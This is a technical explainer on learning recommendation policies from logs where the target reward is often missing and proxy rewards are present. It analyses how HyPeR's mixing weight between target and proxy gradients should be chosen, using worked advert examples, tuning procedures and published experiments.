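The adapted LOPE had an error of 0.14 in sepsis, but this does not fairly test the original method. Nam and colleagues point out that LOPE was designed for single decisions, and their version accounts only for the next action after the trial. Its regression also had no historical records of vasopressors to learn their effect from. In the appendix, which varies how often the new policy acts at random, LOPE had a slightly lower error than all four variants for two of the eight policies.

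## Mixing the two gradients: how bias and variance depend on the weight

The corrected estimator and LOPE use the proxy to estimate the target more precisely. HyPeR, short for Hybrid Policy Optimization for Partially-Observed Reward, also pushes the policy towards actions that earn more of the proxy itself. Takehi and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, estimate the gradient as

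$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\text{HyPeR}}=(1-\gamma)\,\nabla_\theta\hat V_r+\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\hat V_s.$$

The first gradient is the three-term corrected estimate, and the second is a doubly robust estimate of the proxy's gradient. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches proxy-only learning.

Mixing a noisy unbiased gradient with a lower-variance biased one predates HyPeR. *Interpolated Policy Gradient* (2017) gives weight $1-\nu$ to a gradient computed from sampled rewards and weight $\nu$ to one computed from a fitted model of future reward. Both gradients are for the same reward, and the second is biased because the model is inaccurate and its data come from other policies. HyPeR's second gradient is for a different reward, so it can point in the wrong direction even when it is estimated perfectly.

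### What the designer wants and what training uses

Some designers care about the proxy for its own sake. Takehi and colleagues therefore define a combined objective,

$$V_c(\pi;\beta)=(1-\beta)\,V_r(\pi)+\beta\,V_s(\pi),$$

where $V_r$ is the average target reward and $V_s$ the average proxy reward. The objective weight $\beta$ is a judgement about what is worth having. Suppose the shop scores a click as 1 and a purchase as 1. In CLICKBAIT, B leads A by 0.04 in purchases and trails it by 0.10 in clicks, so a shop with $\beta$ above 0.286 should show A.

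The mixing weight $\gamma$ is only a training setting. A shop that cares only about purchases has $\beta=0$ and may still train with $\gamma=0.1$. A $\gamma$ above 0.286 would be a mistake for that shop, because the policy would move towards A on average even though B is the better advert.

With $\gamma=\beta$, HyPeR is unbiased for the combined objective, but Takehi and colleagues argue that a different $\gamma$ can produce a better policy. They illustrate this with the sum of two unknown quantities, $X+Y$. If the estimate of $X$ is less noisy than the estimate of $Y$, giving $X$ extra weight reduces the variance of the total but adds some bias. The proxy's gradient is usually less noisy than the target's because no proxy rewards are missing. In their conference slides, Takehi and colleagues say more generally that "it is often better to strategically introduce bias" when there are several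 rewards.

The best $\gamma$ is defined as the one whose trained policy scores highest under $\beta$, and it is found by searching on held-out data. This definition gives no formula for $\gamma$, but there is one for the narrower aim of minimizing the squared error of the gradient estimate.

### The weight that minimises squared error

Let $G_r$ and $G_s$ be the true gradients of the target and the proxy, and let $D=G_s-G_r$. The gradient of the combined objective is $G_r+\beta D$, and HyPeR's estimate averages $G_r+\gamma D$. Its bias is therefore

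$$\text{Bias}=(\gamma-\beta)\,D.$$

The noise comes from both estimates. Let $V_r$ be the variance of one record's contribution to the target gradient, summed over the coordinates of the gradient, let $V_s$ be the same for the proxy gradient, and let $C$ be their covariance. Treating the prediction models as fixed, the variance with $n$ records is

$$\text{Variance}=\frac{(1-\gamma)^2V_r+\gamma^2V_s+2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,C}{n}.$$

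The expected squared error is $(\gamma-\beta)^2|D|^2$ plus this variance. Setting its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ to zero gives

$$(\gamma-\beta)|D|^2+\frac{-(1-\gamma)V_r+\gamma V_s+(1-2\gamma)C}{n}=0,$$

and solving for $\gamma$ gives the error-minimising weight,

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\beta\,|D|^2+(V_r-C)/n}{|D|^2+(V_r+V_s-2C)/n}.$$

With $\beta=0$, this is a standard formula for combining an unbiased estimate with a biased one. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, call it generally known and trace such combinations back to 1969 work on forecasting. One of their motivating examples is a trial where predictions from short-term surrogates provide the less noisy but possibly biased estimate.

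The optimal weight $\gamma^*$ is a weighted average of $\beta$, which removes the bias, and $(V_r-C)/(V_r+V_s-2C)$, which minimises the variance. The average weights $\beta$ in proportion to $|D|^2$, the true squared disagreement between the gradients, and the variance-minimising value in proportion to $(V_r+V_s-2C)/n$, the noise in the estimated disagreement. When these two quantities are equal, $\gamma^*$ lies halfway between the two values.

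More records reduce the noise but leave $D$ unchanged, so $\gamma^*$ approaches $\beta$ as the log grows. If the proxy has $D=0$, however, the variance-minimising weight is best for a log of any size. Missing or noisier targets raise $V_r$, which moves $\gamma^*$ towards 1. The table shows the effect in the two-advert example for a shop with $\beta=0$.

| Records in the log | Purchase outcomes known | $\gamma^*$, CLICKBAIT | $\gamma^*$, ALIGNED |
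| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In CLICKBAIT with 2% of outcomes known, $\gamma^*$ is well above 0.286, so the estimate with the smallest squared error favours the wrong advert on average.

In a policy with many contexts, $|D|^2$ sums the disagreement over every parameter, and the same $\gamma$ applies to every context. If clicks are a poor guide to purchases for phone users but not for desktop users, the formula gives a compromise that suits neither group. The best weight can also change during training, because both gradients depend on the current policy. In the two-advert example, the best weight stays the same if the shop estimates both gradients from each advert's average purchases and clicks, because changing the policy then multiplies both estimates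 by the same factor.

### Choosing a weight in CLICKBAIT and ALIGNED

The numbers below are for 1,000 records, 200 of them with known purchase outcomes, and a shop with $\beta=0$. For simplicity, the target estimate is the plain difference in purchase rates. At the starting policy, each gradient is a quarter of the corresponding difference, and this factor cancels in the formula for $\gamma^*$.

The estimated difference in purchase rates has a variance of 0.0021, and the difference in click rates 0.00098. Visitors have to click before they buy, so the two estimates are positively correlated, with a covariance of about 0.00027 in CLICKBAIT and 0.00026 in ALIGNED. The click lead is $-0.10$ in CLICKBAIT, which makes $D=-0.10-0.04=-0.14$ and

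$$\gamma^*=\frac{0.0021-0.00027}{0.14^2+0.0021+0.00098-2(0.00027)}\approx0.08.$$

In ALIGNED, $D=0.10-0.04=0.06$, and the same calculation gives a weight of 0.30. For these and other weights, the next table shows the squared error relative to using purchases alone and, under the usual normal approximation, how often the shop picks B.

| Weight on clicks ($\gamma$) | Squared error, CLICKBAIT | Picks B, CLICKBAIT | Squared error, ALIGNED | Picks B, ALIGNED |
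| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 81% | 1.00 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.88 | 85% |
| 0.30 | 1.42 | 48% | 0.74 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 2.76 | 16% | 0.86 | 99% |
| 0.94 | 8.66 | 0.1% | 1.94 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 9.78 | under 0.1% | 2.18 | over 99.9% |

In CLICKBAIT, a weight of 0.08 lowers the squared error by 7% but makes the shop worse at choosing. The clicks reduce the standard error from 0.046 to 0.043, but they also reduce B's expected lead from 0.040 to 0.029. The lead falls from 0.87 standard errors to 0.67, so the shop picks B 75% of the time instead of 81%.

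In ALIGNED, the squared error is lowest at a weight of 0.30, but the shop chooses correctly most often at 0.94. At that weight, the squared error is nearly twice what it would be with purchases alone. The estimate of B's lead is much too large, and the shop almost never picks A.

Replacing the plain difference with HyPeR's corrected estimate changes little. The error-minimising weights fall to 0.07 and 0.27 because the target estimate is less noisy. In CLICKBAIT, the shop would then pick B 78% of the time, compared with 83% with the corrected estimate alone.

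### Why a smaller error can lead to worse choices

Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, study firms that want to use old experiments to estimate the effect of a new product change. They prove that if the analyst knows the bias and the variances, giving some weight to a single biased source always lowers the squared error, however large the bias. For independent estimates and $\beta=0$, the squared error falls by

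$$\frac{(V_r/n)^2}{|D|^2+(V_r+V_s)/n}.$$

This is always positive. When the estimates share records, as in the shop's log, the error-minimising weight is positive only if $V_r$ exceeds $C$.

The theorem holds even when the biased source contains no information about the target. In the worked example, a proxy that always equals zero has an error-minimising weight of 0.57, and using that weight lowers the squared error by 57%. But this only multiplies the estimated purchase lead by 0.43, which leaves its sign unchanged, so the shop still picks B 81% of the time. Mixing a policy gradient with zero likewise shortens the policy's steps without changing their direction.

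Squared error matters if the shop wants to know how many extra purchases B brings, for example to decide how much to pay for it. To choose between two adverts, the shop only needs the sign of the difference. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) illustrates the distinction with two predictions of how an advert affects one person. One is closer to the truth but negative. The other is far too high, but it leads to the right decision because it is correctly positive.

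Whether a noisy unbiased estimate leads to better decisions than a steadier biased one depends on the size and direction of the bias. If the bias moves the estimate to the wrong side of the decision threshold, the biased estimate makes worse decisions. With a somewhat smaller bias in the same direction, the two can be about equally good, because the lower noise makes up for the bias. If the bias moves the estimate further onto the correct side, the biased estimate is better. Clicks have the harmful kind of bias in CLICKBAIT and the helpful kind in ALIGNED.

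Fernández-Loría and Provost used Criteo data on about 14 million users to compare two decision trees. The first predicted the effect of an advert, and the second predicted who would buy without seeing it. The second tree was trained only on the 15% of users to whom Criteo had shown no advert. For any number of users targeted, targeting by the second tree's predictions raised conversions at least as much as targeting by the first tree's estimated effects.

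Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022), in *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, explain how bias can help with ranking. They call a bias aligned if it never shrinks as the true effect grows. An aligned bias widens the gaps between options, so noise reverses their order less often. In their example, two people have baseline chances of 20% and 10% of acting without treatment, and their treatment effects differ by 3.7 percentage points. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points, noise reverses the order of the estimated effects 19% of the time, but it reverses the order of the estimated baseline chances, which differ by 10 points, only 1% of the time.

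The click rate in ALIGNED exceeds the purchase rate by 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B, so the bias is larger for the better advert. In CLICKBAIT the excess is 0.40 for A and 0.26 for B, so the bias favours the worse advert. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prove that, when both scores are equally noisy, a score with an aligned bias ranks people at least as well as an unbiased score for any number of people treated. Clicks are also less noisy than the purchase estimates, which is a further advantage.

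### The weight that is best for choosing

For two actions, the weight that gives the most correct choices has its own formula. Let $L_r$ be the better action's true lead in the target and $L_s$ its lead in the proxy, which is negative if the proxy favours the other action. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a correct choice rises with the blended lead divided by its standard error,

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)L_r+\gamma L_s}{\sqrt{\text{Variance}(\gamma)}}.$$

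The variance is the one given earlier, with $V_r$, $V_s$ and $C$ now measured for the estimated leads. When both the numerator and the denominator below are positive, the ratio is largest at

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=\frac{V_rL_s-C\,L_r}{V_sL_r-C\,L_s}.$$

In ALIGNED this gives $\gamma=0.94$. In CLICKBAIT the numerator is negative, so the best weight between 0 and 1 is zero. A small weight on the proxy improves the choice only if $L_s/L_r$ is greater than $C/V_r$, which is about 0.13 in the example. The ratio $L_s/L_r$ is 2.5 in ALIGNED and $-2.5$ in CLICKBAIT. The threshold is above zero because the clicks share some of their noise with the purchases, so the proxy lead must have the right sign and not be too small.

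This formula does not depend on the number of records, because a larger log reduces all the variances by the same factor. In ALIGNED, the best weight is 0.94 whether the shop has 200 records or 5,000, but the weight that minimises squared error falls from 0.56 to 0.09. Minimising squared error therefore makes the shop give up a helpful proxy as the log grows, although by then it would probably choose correctly anyway.

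Both formulas require the true leads, but a shop that knew them could simply pick B. The shop has to choose a weight without knowing whether it is in CLICKBAIT or ALIGNED. A weight of 0.30 raises the chance of a correct choice from 81% to 95% in ALIGNED but lowers it to 48% in CLICKBAIT. The shop would have to think ALIGNED at least 70% likely for that weight to do better than ignoring the clicks.

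### A weight for many experiments at Netflix

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) looks for the weights on the proxy and the target that give the largest expected gain in the target over many experiments. The "north star" is the outcome a company ultimately cares about, which is the target reward here. Each experiment compares a product change with the current version and measures the proxy and the target for every user. The company launches the change if a weighted average of the two estimated effects is significantly above zero.

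Past experiments show how the true effects on the proxy and the target vary together. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of those true effects, $\Gamma$ the covariance of each with the true effect on the target, and $N$ the covariance matrix of the estimation errors, which shrinks as experiments grow. For a significance test with critical value $z$, the approximately optimal weights are proportional to

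$$\big(\Sigma+(1+z^2)N\big)^{-1}\Gamma.$$

This resembles a regression of the target effect on both estimated effects, with a penalty for noisy measures. As the experiments grow, $N$ approaches zero and all the weight goes to the target. With little data, the proxy can get most of the weight if its effects are large compared with its noise and are correlated with effects on the target. A stricter significance test increases the penalty and usually shifts weight towards the more precise proxy.

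Chou's best proxy weight for decisions falls as the sample grows, while the weight in ALIGNED does not. They differ because Chou uses one weight for many experiments, and in some of them the proxy disagrees with the target. Large samples let the company rely on the target in those cases. In Chou's simulations, a company that looked only at the proxy launched changes with no effect on the target too often, and in most settings larger experiments made this worse.

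Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix experiments with 50 treatment arms, using plays as the target and clicks as the proxy. The effects on clicks varied by about 12 times their average standard error, while the effects on plays varied by twice theirs. The best weight on clicks was 100% below about 2 million users per arm, 52% at the median size of 5 million, and about 10% at 25 million.

The blend had a higher expected return than either measure alone at every size above 2 million, and clicks alone did better than plays alone up to 25 million. These returns come from a model fitted to the same experiments, so they do not measure what Netflix gained by using the blend. The model also assumes that effects are normally distributed. In the Netflix data, the effects on clicks and plays were strongly and positively related, which makes this setting closer to ALIGNED than to CLICKBAIT.

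### Why the weight depends on the proxy's units

If the shop multiplies every proxy reward by a constant $k$, it also multiplies the proxy's gradient by $k$. The direction of the blended gradient depends on $\gamma k/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma$ has no fixed meaning until the shop has chosen $k$. In CLICKBAIT, the blend starts to favour A at $\gamma=0.286$ if a click counts as 1, at 0.04 if it counts as 10, and at 0.60 if it counts as 0.267 purchases, the average conversion rate in the log. A weight of 0.30 therefore favours A on the first two scales and B on the third. Chou's 52% also depends on how Netflix measures clicks and plays, so it does not mean that clicks decide about half of the launches.

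HyPeR's formula simply adds the secondary rewards. Takehi and colleagues use four in their experiment on short videos. Watching a video for at least twice its length earns 1 point, and watching less than half of it costs 1 point. The other two favour newer videos and longer videos, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The longest video therefore gets 1 point more than the shortest, the same amount a user earns it by watching it twice. Measuring length in seconds instead would change both the objective and the trained policy, even if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ stayed the same.

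One common remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation across visits, which is about 0.50 for clicks and 0.32 for purchases. Mixing the scaled rewards equally is equivalent to putting a weight of 0.40 on clicks in the original scale, so the mix still favours A in CLICKBAIT. This division gives the rewards a similar numerical scale, but it doesn't measure how many purchases a click is worth to the shop.

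Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend normalising each reward separately when training language models on several rewards, such as accuracy and length. They find that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximises the easy one whatever its weight. They get better results by giving the easy reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. The shop could not do this for the 800 visits whose purchase outcomes it does not know.

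*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) recommends the opposite for controlling a hybrid lorry engine with six costs. It proves that dividing each cost by its spread $s_i$ replaces the intended weight $w_i$ with one proportional to $w_i/s_i$. The spreads depend on the current policy, so the effective weights drift during training. When costs are already on a common scale, as these are, it makes sense to add them first and normalise the total. The same applies to a shop that has stated $\beta$ in meaningful units.

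For a shop with $\beta=0$, the useful scale for clicks is the one on which a difference in clicks predicts the difference in purchases. In ALIGNED, clicks correctly favour B but exaggerate its lead by a factor of 2.5. This exaggeration adds bias to the squared error, so the error-minimising weight is only 0.30. If the shop counted each click as 0.4, the click lead would equal the purchase lead and $D$ would be zero. The error-minimising weight would then be 0.97, which gives the same blend as 0.94 on the original scale, so the two criteria would agree.

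The shop cannot find the factor of 0.4 without knowing the true leads, but it can estimate the average number of purchases per click, which is 0.267. With clicks scaled by that average, the error-minimising weight in ALIGNED is 0.92, and the shop picks B about 99.9% of the time. In CLICKBAIT the weight is 0.31, and the squared error is 30% lower than with purchases alone, but the shop picks B only 72% of the time. Scaling the clicks in CLICKBAIT by any other positive factor would not make them favour B.

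## Choosing the weight on held-out logs, and how the mixed method performed

The formulas for the best weight depend on the true leads in purchases and clicks, which the shop does not know. Takehi and colleagues instead train one policy for each candidate weight $\gamma$, score every policy on records kept out of training, and keep the weight whose policy scores highest.

### The tuning procedure

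For a log of $n$ records, the procedure has five steps.

1. Split the log into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Draw $n$ records at random from the training part, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
3. For each candidate $\gamma$, train a policy on the drawn records with HyPeR.
4. Estimate the value of each policy on the held-out part, giving the proxy a share of $\beta$ and the target the rest.
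5. Keep the $\gamma$ with the highest estimate and use it to train the final policy on the whole log.

A shop that cares only about purchases therefore scores every policy on purchases alone, however much weight clicks had in training. If the clicks led the policy to choose the wrong advert, the purchase score should show it, as long as the held-out logs contain enough purchase outcomes.

### What resampling does to the training data

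Without step 2, each trial policy would learn from fewer records than the final policy. Takehi and colleagues argue that this would make the trial gradients noisier without changing their bias, so tuning would put too much weight on the proxy. They say that drawing $n$ records reduces this problem by making the training set as large as the full log.

Their worry about the plain split is reasonable whenever the best weight depends on the size of the log. But resampling can't fix it, because repeated records carry no new information. Let $m$ be the number of records in the training part and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one record's contribution to the gradient. The average over those $m$ records has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and drawing $n$ of them at random adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$:

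$$\text{Variance}\approx\sigma^2\Big(\frac1m+\frac1n\Big).$$

If the shop holds out 30% of its log, the variance is $1.43\,\sigma^2/n$ with a plain split and $2.43\,\sigma^2/n$ after resampling, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for the full log. Resampling therefore makes the trial runs less like the final one.

In the worked example, the shop would draw 1,000 records from a training part of 700. The draws would contain about 530 different records, including about 106 of the 140 known purchase outcomes. A policy trained on purchases alone picks B 81% of the time with the full log, 77% with the 700 records and 71% with the resampled records. In CLICKBAIT, the weight that minimises squared error is 0.08 on the full log, 0.11 on the 700 records and 0.17 after resampling, so resampling increases the upward push on the weight that it was supposed to remove.

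Researchers who train groups of neural networks have seen the same effect. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) notes that drawing $N$ records from $N$ with replacement gives a network only about 63% of the distinct records, which can hurt its performance. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), networks trained on resampled data had errors roughly 3% to 38% larger across all eight datasets. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also found that resampling gave worse results in every experiment.

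Takehi and colleagues nevertheless report that resampling produced better policies than plain splitting for a range of $\beta$ in their simulations. It also produced lower average weights, although the variance formula predicts higher ones. The gain must have some other cause, possibly the length of training. If a run makes a fixed number of passes through its data, a larger dataset gives it more gradient steps. A policy that gets too few steps may do better with a high $\gamma$ simply because the summed proxies produce a larger gradient and move it further. Resampling would then help by giving the trial policies as many steps as the final one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to train the plain-split policies for the same number of steps and see whether the gain disappears.

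### How little a small held-out part can tell the shop

The shop's 300 held-out records include about 60 known purchase outcomes, 30 for each advert. With a single context, a fully trained policy always shows A or always shows B, so tuning the weight means comparing those two policies on these outcomes.

When the shop scores "always B", each B record has an importance weight of 2, and dividing by the observation probability multiplies that by 5. One known purchase of B therefore counts as 10 and raises the estimated value by $10/300=0.033$, nearly as much as B's true lead of 0.04. On average, the held-out part contains 4.2 known purchases of B and 3 of A. The estimated lead has a standard error of 0.084, so B scores higher only 68% of the time. To rank B first 95% of the time, the shop would need about 3,600 records in the held-out part alone.

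To see how this affects the final decision, suppose the shop tries only $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$, uses a plain split, and keeps $\gamma=0$ if both trial policies choose the same advert. It then trains on the full log with the chosen weight. The table gives the approximate probability that the final policy chooses B.

| How the shop sets $\gamma$ | CLICKBAIT | ALIGNED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 (purchases alone) | 81% | 81% |
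| The weight with the higher held-out score | 61% | 88% |
| 1 only if its score leads by more than one standard error | 78% | 82% |

Tuning hurts the shop more in CLICKBAIT than it helps in ALIGNED, so it would be worthwhile only if the shop thought ALIGNED nearly three times as likely as CLICKBAIT. The cautious rule in the last row avoids most of the harm but also loses most of the benefit, because 60 outcomes are too few to tell the two cases apart.

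The two-advert example is a hard case, since the candidate policies never agree. In a problem with many contexts, a policy trained with $\gamma=0.4$ and one trained with $\gamma=0.5$ will choose the same action for most visitors. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, show that the difference between two policies' values can then be much easier to estimate than either value. For estimates $\hat V_1$ and $\hat V_2$ from the same records,

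$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_1-\hat V_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_1)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_2)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat V_1,\hat V_2).$$

A lucky purchase raises both scores equally where the policies agree, so it does not affect the comparison. A positive $\beta$ also helps, because the proxy part of the score uses every held-out record.

### Why the winning score is too high

Even if every held-out score is unbiased, the highest one is not. A policy can come out on top because it is good or because its score happened to be too high, and picking the maximum favours both. Write $\hat V(\gamma)$ for the held-out score of the policy trained with weight $\gamma$ and $V(\gamma)$ for its true value. Let $\hat\gamma$ be the weight with the best score and $\gamma_{\text{best}}$ the one with the best true value. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy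 Learning*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\hat\gamma)\big]\;\ge\;V(\gamma_{\text{best}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat\gamma)\big].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the winning score is at least as high as the score of $\gamma_{\text{best}}$, which on average equals the true value of $\gamma_{\text{best}}$. The right-hand one holds because no candidate has a higher true value than $\gamma_{\text{best}}$. When the shop compares "always A" and "always B" on its 300 held-out records, the winning score averages about 0.157, which is higher than the better policy's true value of 0.14. The policy the shop chooses is worth 0.127 on average.

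The loss from choosing badly depends on how much the errors differ between candidates. If $\tau(\gamma)=\hat V(\gamma)-V(\gamma)$ is the overestimate for a given weight, another of Saito and Nomura's results implies

$$V(\gamma_{\text{best}})-V(\hat\gamma)\;\le\;\tau(\hat\gamma)-\tau(\gamma_{\text{best}}).$$

An overestimate that is the same for all candidates does not affect which one is chosen. The choice becomes unreliable when a few candidates have very large overestimates, which is likely when importance weights are large.

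They also bound the overestimation for a finite set of candidates. With $K$ candidates and $n$ held-out records, the winning score exceeds the best true value by at most $\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. Adding candidates loosens the bound only slightly, because it depends on $K$ through a logarithm. But the bound assumes that no record contributes more than 1 to the score. In the shop's held-out records, a known purchase contributes 10, which makes the bound too loose to use.

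Their simulation had ten actions, 1,000 training records and 1,000 held-out records, all with known rewards. An adaptive search tried 1,000 combinations of settings, concentrating on those similar to earlier high scorers. When the logging policy chose actions at random, tuning found a much better policy. When the logging policy was moderately good, the held-out score kept rising during the search but the true value hardly changed. When the logging policy already earned about 97% of the best possible reward, the search started from that policy and ended with a significantly worse one, even though the held-out score improved greatly. Random search did better in that case because the adaptive search tried more settings whose held-out scores were large overestimates.

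Tuning one mixing weight is a milder problem than searching 1,000 combinations because there are fewer candidates, and neighbouring weights produce similar policies whose errors largely cancel. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that tuning overestimates the policy value and suggest Saito and Nomura's corrections.

### More careful ways to use the held-out part

Saito and Nomura make two corrections. They replace each score with a lower confidence bound, the score minus a multiple of its standard error, so a policy can't be chosen because of a few lucky records with large weights. They also blend each candidate with the logging policy, and increase the logging policy's share if it keeps beating the candidates in significance tests. With the near-optimal logging policy, the lower bound improved the final policy's value by 1.6%, and blending improved it by 23.6%. On real logs from a fashion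 retailer, the two together raised the click rate only from 0.5199% to 0.5214%, averaged over five runs.

*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) compared three lower bounds for choosing among 48 trained policies. Its own bound, which adapts to the variance of each score, was best or statistically tied for best in every case. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, 2025) applies similar caution during training by optimising both a policy's estimated value and its chance of passing a later significance test. A lower bound protects against noise in the target scores but does not make a mismatched proxy more accurate.

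Cross-validation uses the known targets more efficiently. The shop would split the log into, say, five parts, train policies on four and score them on the fifth, repeat this for each part, and average the scores. All 200 known purchase outcomes would contribute to the scores instead of 60, and each training run would use 80% of the log. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) found that this works well for choosing between estimators of a fixed policy's value. It leaves for future work the case of policy learning, in which the tuned settings have to suit whatever policy the training produces.

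*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) presents a way to choose when to stop training a reward model, and to estimate a policy's value, without held-out records. It uses only the training records and corrects for the model having already fitted them. The policy has to be fixed in advance, so the method doesn't directly cover policies that the shop learned from the same log.

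None of these makes the winning score a fair forecast of future sales. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that the overestimation arises when the same records are used to both optimise and evaluate a policy. To get a fair estimate after tuning, the shop would need a third, separate part of the log that it had not used for training or for choosing the weight.

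### The simulated experiments

In Takehi and colleagues' simulation, each context is a list of ten random numbers, and the policy chooses among ten actions. A log has 2,000 records by default, with five proxy rewards on every record and the target reward on a random 20%. The logging policy's parameters are random and unrelated to the rewards. The parameter $\lambda$, 0.7 by default, controls how much the proxies determine the target. At $\lambda=1$, the expected target is a weighted sum of the expected proxies, and at lower values it also depends directly on the context and action. The objective gives the proxies a share of $\beta=0.3$. The researchers ran each configuration 100 times.

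The experiments compared HyPeR with target-only learning (r-IPS and r-DR) and proxy-only learning (s-IPS and s-DR). The proxy-only methods combined the five proxies using the true coefficients plus some noise, an advantage they would lack in practice. HyPeR's proxy gradient just added the five together.

With $\gamma=\beta$, HyPeR had the highest combined value at every observation probability, partly because r-DR and the corrected estimator ($\gamma=0$) don't optimize the proxy rewards, which make up 30% of the score. Target value alone is a fairer comparison, and HyPeR with $\gamma=\beta$ also beat the target-only and proxy-only methods on that measure. It beat $\gamma=0$ as well when few targets were known. This is the best evidence in the paper that adding the proxy's own gradient can help even a designer who wants only the target. The advantage in target value was clearest for small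 logs.

A simpler way of combining the rewards did worse than HyPeR. It used the target where the log had it, filled in the proxy score $F(s)$ where it did not, and applied the ordinary doubly robust estimator. If the target is missing at random, the expected gradient of this method is

$$p\,G_r+(1-p)\,G_F,$$

where $G_r$ is the target's gradient and $G_F$ the gradient of $F(s)$. The share of missing targets thus sets the weight on the proxy, however good or bad the proxy is. In CLICKBAIT, with clicks as $F(s)$ and a fifth of purchases known, clicks would get a weight of 0.8 and the policy would move towards A.

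Noisier proxies hurt HyPeR less than they hurt proxy-only learning. HyPeR also kept its lead in combined value when the researchers estimated the observation probabilities instead of using the true ones. Tuning helped here because it could shift weight to the proxy gradient, which doesn't depend on those probabilities.

Takehi and colleagues report that HyPeR with the tuned weight always beat HyPeR with $\gamma=\beta$ and every other feasible method in the simulations that varied $\beta$. They give the policy values as curves, and the formula printed for the vertical scale cannot be the one they describe. They say that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The printed formula is

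$$\frac{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_\theta)}{V(\pi_\theta)-V(\pi_{\text{unif}})},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_{\text{unif}}$ the random one. This gives 0 for the best policy and divides by zero for the random one. A policy halfway between them would score 1. The formula that fits the description is

$$\frac{V(\pi_\theta)-V(\pi_{\text{unif}})}{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{unif}})}.$$

The printed version is probably a misprint, since they treat higher scores as better. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check which version the code uses.

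### The test on short-video data

Most recommendation logs can't show what would have happened if a user had seen a different video. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, collected a dataset that nearly can. They selected 1,411 users and 3,327 videos on the Kuaishou app, choosing pairs that already had many viewings. Over 15 days, they inserted the videos that a user had not yet seen into that user's feed. The result covers 99.6% of all user-video pairs. The rest are missing because some users had blocked certain creators. (Takehi and colleagues give the number of videos as 3,317, but *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) also has 3,327.)

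Researchers can look up the outcome of almost any recommendation in this table, so they don't have to invent a reward function. Takehi and colleagues simulated a logging policy that chose among 100 randomly selected videos. They then hid 80% of the targets at random. They trained on 988 users and evaluated on the other 423, again with 100 runs and $\beta=0.3$. The default log had 1,000 records, so it contained about 200 known targets, or about two per video.

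HyPeR did far better than r-DR and s-DR in combined value, both with $\gamma=\beta$ and with the tuned weight. Tuning helped most when the log was small or few targets were known. HyPeR also had higher target and proxy values. Every method did worse with more videos to choose from, but HyPeR stayed ahead at all sizes from 25 to 800 videos.

The choice of rewards makes this test easier than a real case of missing targets. The target is the watch ratio (watching time divided by the video's length), and two of the four proxies only record whether this ratio reached 2 or fell below 0.5. So even when the experiment hides the target, these two proxies still indicate whether it was low, medium or high. The corrected estimator can use them to predict the hidden ratio much more accurately than clicks could predict purchases. A platform that had lost the watching time could not compute these proxies.

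The other two proxies, the video's age and length, are properties the platform knows before it recommends anything, not reactions from the viewer. r-DR is not rewarded for choosing newer or longer videos, which again favours HyPeR in the combined value.

Learning from the target alone gave a poor proxy value, and Takehi and colleagues conclude from this that the proxies were not closely related to the target. But noise in the few known targets could also cause that result, as could the rewards for age and length, so it doesn't show that the threshold proxies were poor predictors of watching time.

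### The best weights and the tuned weights

In the simulations, the researchers could compute the true value of every trained policy. They recorded the weight that gave the best policy in each run, then averaged these weights across runs. The table compares these averages with the weights found by tuning.

| $\beta$ | Simulation, best | Simulation, plain split | Simulation, resampled | KuaiRec, best | KuaiRec, resampled |
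| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

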